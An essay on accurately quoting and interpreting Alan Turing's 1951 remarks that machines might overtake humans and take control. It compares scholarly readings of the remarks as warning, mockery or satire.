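Paraphrases need checking against the text as much as quotations do, and on a strict reading one sentence in this version is still inaccurate. Turing mentions the machines' long lives and conversations after saying that they would overtake us, and he offers both as reasons to expect the machines to take control. The word "since" makes them reasons for the overtaking instead, much as the 2018 post does. The sentence should say, "He thought they would probably soon overtake us, and added that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other."

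Proudfoot's later sentence about "runaway AI" needs a smaller correction. Its opening condition should read "Even if we kept control of machines more intelligent than ourselves", and "greatly humbled" can stay.

The full correction is several times as long as Proudfoot's paragraph. A writer with less space should quote only one of the talks, for example: "In a lecture in about 1951, Turing said that if thinking machines were possible, we should at some stage 'have to expect the machines to take control'." This leaves out Turing's reasons and his reference to *Erewhon*, but it keeps his assumption and doesn't use the other talk's date.

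## What each passage can be cited for: warning, mockery or satire

A writer can quote and cite Turing correctly and still misjudge how seriously he meant it. People who cite him as an early voice on AI risk usually take both lines as warnings. Diane Proudfoot thinks he was making fun of people who feared the machines. Bernardo Gonçalves also reads the lines as ironic, but thinks Turing took the prospect of such machines seriously and directed the irony at intellectuals who wanted to protect their own position. None of these readings fits both talks equally well.

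### The case for a warning

The Third Programme talk is the best evidence for reading Turing's remarks as a warning. He uses the word "danger" twice, says it can give us anxiety, gives his own estimate of how near it is, and then refuses to offer the usual comfort.

Turing does, however, put the whole passage under "the irrational arguments". But the mistake he calls irrational is denying that machines could think because one dislikes the idea. Someone can reject that reasoning and still find the dislike understandable.

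In his 1950 paper, Turing describes the "Heads in the Sand" objection that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. He says consolation would be more appropriate than refutation, and suggests looking for it in the transmigration of souls. He is mocking people who believe whatever comforts them, and he leaves open whether the consequences would be dreadful. He also says that the argument "affects most of us who think about it at all", which seems to include him.

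He was even less dismissive in "Intelligent Machinery", a report he wrote for the National Physical Laboratory in 1948, which Copeland reprints. It lists reasons why people assume that machines can't be intelligent. One is an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have intellectual rivals. Another is a religious feeling that building such machines would be "Promethean irreverence", after Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. Turing calls both objections "purely emotional" and says they don't really need refuting. That phrase sounds contemptuous when quoted without his remark a few lines later that these arguments "cannot be wholly ignored", because the idea of intelligence is itself emotional. He says that anyone who feels their influence is bound to be "rather uneasy about the whole project". He also reports that people who admit that rival machines are possible all think they would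 be very disagreeable, but he doesn't say whether he agrees.

Turing wanted people to try to build intelligent machines. His 1950 paper ends with the hope that machines will eventually compete with men "in all purely intellectual fields", as *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) points out. Seven months later he was talking about danger on the radio. People can hope to build something and also worry about where it will lead, so a writer who quotes only Turing's worry leaves out his hope.

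The '51 Society lecture is a weaker warning because Turing doesn't name a harm. He makes a conditional prediction and leaves his listeners to decide how they feel about it. The best evidence for reading it as a warning is the word "therefore", which shows that he is drawing a conclusion from reasons. When he says "for the sake of argument", he is asking the audience to assume something he believes, since he contends earlier in the lecture that people can build machines to "simulate the behaviour of the human mind very closely".

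Modern writers often add the harm themselves. Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* quotes the nephew as saying that nobody could contain a networked machine by "pulling the plug out", and that we need to "seize control over our own destiny". The magazine then prints the "take control" line but leaves out Turing's reference to *Erewhon*. Coming after the nephew's appeal, the line looks like an earlier version of the same warning, although Turing makes no appeal in the lecture.

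### Proudfoot's case for mockery

Turing had plenty to mock in the newspapers of the 1940s, which Proudfoot quotes as predicting that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". Turing was also fond of jokes, and his friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the 1950 paper aloud, always with a smile and sometimes with a giggle. Proudfoot takes the pig and the rat as a dry joke of this kind, and the mention of Butler's satire as a sign that Turing was being ironic. She calls his response "gentle mockery" but grants that it had "a serious edge".

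The pig and the rat are funny, but Turing also uses them to lead up to his claim that the danger from machines is "much closer". That claim would have defeated the purpose if he had wanted the comparison to make the fear look silly. He had made the same comparison in the 1948 report, without naming any animals and without any obvious joke. There he says that some other species might supersede us, that this would be "almost as disagreeable" as having machines for rivals, and that nobody can dispute the theoretical possibility. The pig and the rat look like a livelier version of that comparison for radio.

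Turing's reference to *Erewhon* is evidence only about the lecture, and it doesn't establish that he was being ironic there. It is some evidence of irony, since Butler himself thought the theory absurd. But Turing cites the novel for the way machines would take control, and he could borrow that idea without sharing Butler's opinion of it. Turing's contemporaries could mention the book in earnest. Gonçalves quotes a June 1949 letter to *The Times* in which Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, urged "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. Trethowan thought that even materialists would want to guard themselves against hostile machines, as Butler's Erewhonians did. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a survey of 150 years of writing about evolving machines, also treats Butler as part of a serious tradition, whose most prominent theme is the fear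 that machines will displace humans as the dominant intelligent species.

Trethowan was reacting to Turing's remarks to *The Times*. On 9 June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto out of thoughts and emotions it had felt. When a reporter asked for a reply, Turing said he didn't see why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He didn't exclude even sonnets, though he thought the comparison a little unfair because another machine would appreciate a machine's sonnet better. The *British Medical Journal* commented that he probably didn't mean this "to be taken too seriously". People were already disagreeing about Turing's tone two years before the talks.

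In her 2018 post for Oxford University Press, Proudfoot presents the sonnet remark as a joke about people with utopian hopes for AI. But Turing was answering Jefferson, a sceptic. He returned to the subject in the 1950 paper, where he quotes Jefferson's demand and replies with an imagined oral examination in which a machine defends the wording of its sonnet. He had turned the 1949 joke into an argument, which suggests that he meant the claim behind it. The argument doesn't show how he felt about the outcome, since he told *The Times* only that machines might compete with people, not what would happen if they won.

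In *The Essential Turing*, Copeland writes of the visions in both talks, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." His next sentence begins with "Nevertheless" and credits Turing with a "profound grasp" of what the universal machine could do, at a time when computers were tiny and ran only the simplest programs. Copeland is saying that the visions have become clichés, not that Turing was joking, so the phrase doesn't show that he agrees with Proudfoot. Gonçalves ends his quotation at "comic-strip stuff" and concludes that Copeland seems to treat the remarks as childish comedy, which the next sentence makes hard to believe. Anyone who quotes the phrase should include that sentence.

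Proudfoot's 2018 post also relies on the state of AI at the time. She cites Turing's 1952 estimate that it would take at least 100 years for a computer to pass his test, and writes that progress since then gave no reason to doubt it. That argument is now out of date, since Gonçalves concludes in *Passed the Turing Test* that generative AI can already pass the test. This is evidence about how accurate Turing's forecasts were, but not about whether he was joking when he made them.

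### Gonçalves's case for satire

Gonçalves agrees with Proudfoot that Turing was being ironic, but disagrees about why. He thinks Turing used irony to put a sincere prediction to people who didn't want to hear it, and that Turing's main target was intellectuals in positions of power.

Gonçalves supports this with a complaint Turing made repeatedly. In February 1947 he told the London Mathematical Society that computers might replace their "masters", who planned the instructions, as well as their "servants", who fed in the cards. The masters might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses in "well chosen gibberish". In the 1948 report, Turing says that intellectual people are as unwilling as anyone to admit that mankind could have rivals, and have more to lose. In the 1950 paper, he expects the "Heads in the Sand" objection to be strong among them because they value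 the power of thinking more highly than others do.

This reading suits the '51 Society lecture well. Turing names the intellectuals, and his promise that they would be kept busy trying to match the machines is hardly reassuring. But the target then seems to widen, because the "our" in "our feeble powers" and the "we" who should expect the machines to take control must both include everyone.

Gonçalves goes further, arguing that Turing's machines would help spread power more evenly through society because individual people would teach them, instead of companies or governments. Each machine in the lecture does have its own schoolmaster. But Turing says nothing there about sharing power among people, and he ends the lecture with the machines taking control.

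The Third Programme talk is a poorer fit. Turing says there that "many people" dislike the idea, without singling out intellectuals, and that we should feel humbled "as a species". The last phrase counts against Gonçalves's conclusion that Turing welcomed this lesson less for the human race as a whole than for "chauvinists of all kinds", especially dominant intellectuals. *Passed the Turing Test*, where Gonçalves calls Turing's vision partly a warning against "our anthropocentrism and over-dominant place in nature", describes a broader target that suits this talk much better.

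A private letter is good evidence that Turing took both the possibility of thinking machines and the uncertainty about them seriously, though it contains nothing about danger. He wrote it in about June 1951, within weeks of the broadcast, to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, and *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) prints part of it. Turing tells her that a thinking machine would not be a man but "another species of the thinking genus". He adds that it would probably need far more storage than anyone had, "possibly more than we shall ever have", and that people might never find the right program. He was writing to a colleague about her research, with no public to tease, and his doubts match the "if it comes at all" of the radio talk.

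Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, describes the same attitude in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*. He says Turing regarded machine intelligence as an important conjecture to guide research, not as a dogma. Turing wrote in 1950 that conjectures do no harm as long as people make clear that they are conjectures.

### How combining the talks changes the reading

Proudfoot attaches *Erewhon* to the remark about the pig and the rat, which gives the Third Programme talk a sign of irony it doesn't have. Without *Erewhon*, her case for mockery in that talk has to rest on Turing's own jokes, and he makes those in a passage where he also says the danger is real.

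Combining the talks can also make Turing sound more alarmed. The lecture's line about control is neutral, but it reads as a frightening prediction when placed after "danger" and "anxiety" from the radio talk.

Turing set no date for machines taking control, so he can't be cited for either a deadline or a long period of safety. Quoting the thousand years next to "take control" can suggest the first to a reader who is worried about AI and the second to one who isn't.

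Gonçalves quotes the two passages separately and labels them correctly, but he uses the intellectuals from the lecture to explain who deserved the humbling in the radio talk. Using one talk to interpret the other is fine if the writer says so. A fair version would be: "Turing made fun of intellectuals in the '51 Society lecture, and he may have had them in mind on the radio too."

*Erewhon* is the only satire Turing mentions in the lecture passage. Cutting the reference removes one reason to suspect irony and makes the "take control" line look more like a plain warning.

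### What each passage supports

| Claim about Turing | Third Programme talk | '51 Society lecture |
|---|---|---|
| He called machines superseding us a danger | Yes, a remote one | No |
| He said people would feel humbled | Yes, even if they kept control | No |
| He expected machines to take control | No | Yes, if thinking machines are possible |
| He gave a timescale | Within a thousand years, if at all | Only "at some stage" |
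| He made fun of intellectuals | Not by name | Yes |

"Turing warned" is a fair description of the Third Programme passage if the writer adds that Turing thought the danger remote. For the lecture, "Turing predicted" is safer, if the writer also states Turing's assumption that thinking machines are possible.

Turing doesn't propose a remedy in either passage. He mentions turning off the power only as an example of how people might keep control, and he doesn't ask anyone to stop or restrict the research.

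Turing doesn't predict human extinction. The closest he comes is the word "superseded", and a species can lose its leading position without dying out. He also doesn't describe the machines as hostile. The phrase "hostile intelligences" is Proudfoot's, from the 2018 Oxford University Press post. Turing wrote only of keeping the machines "in a subservient position".
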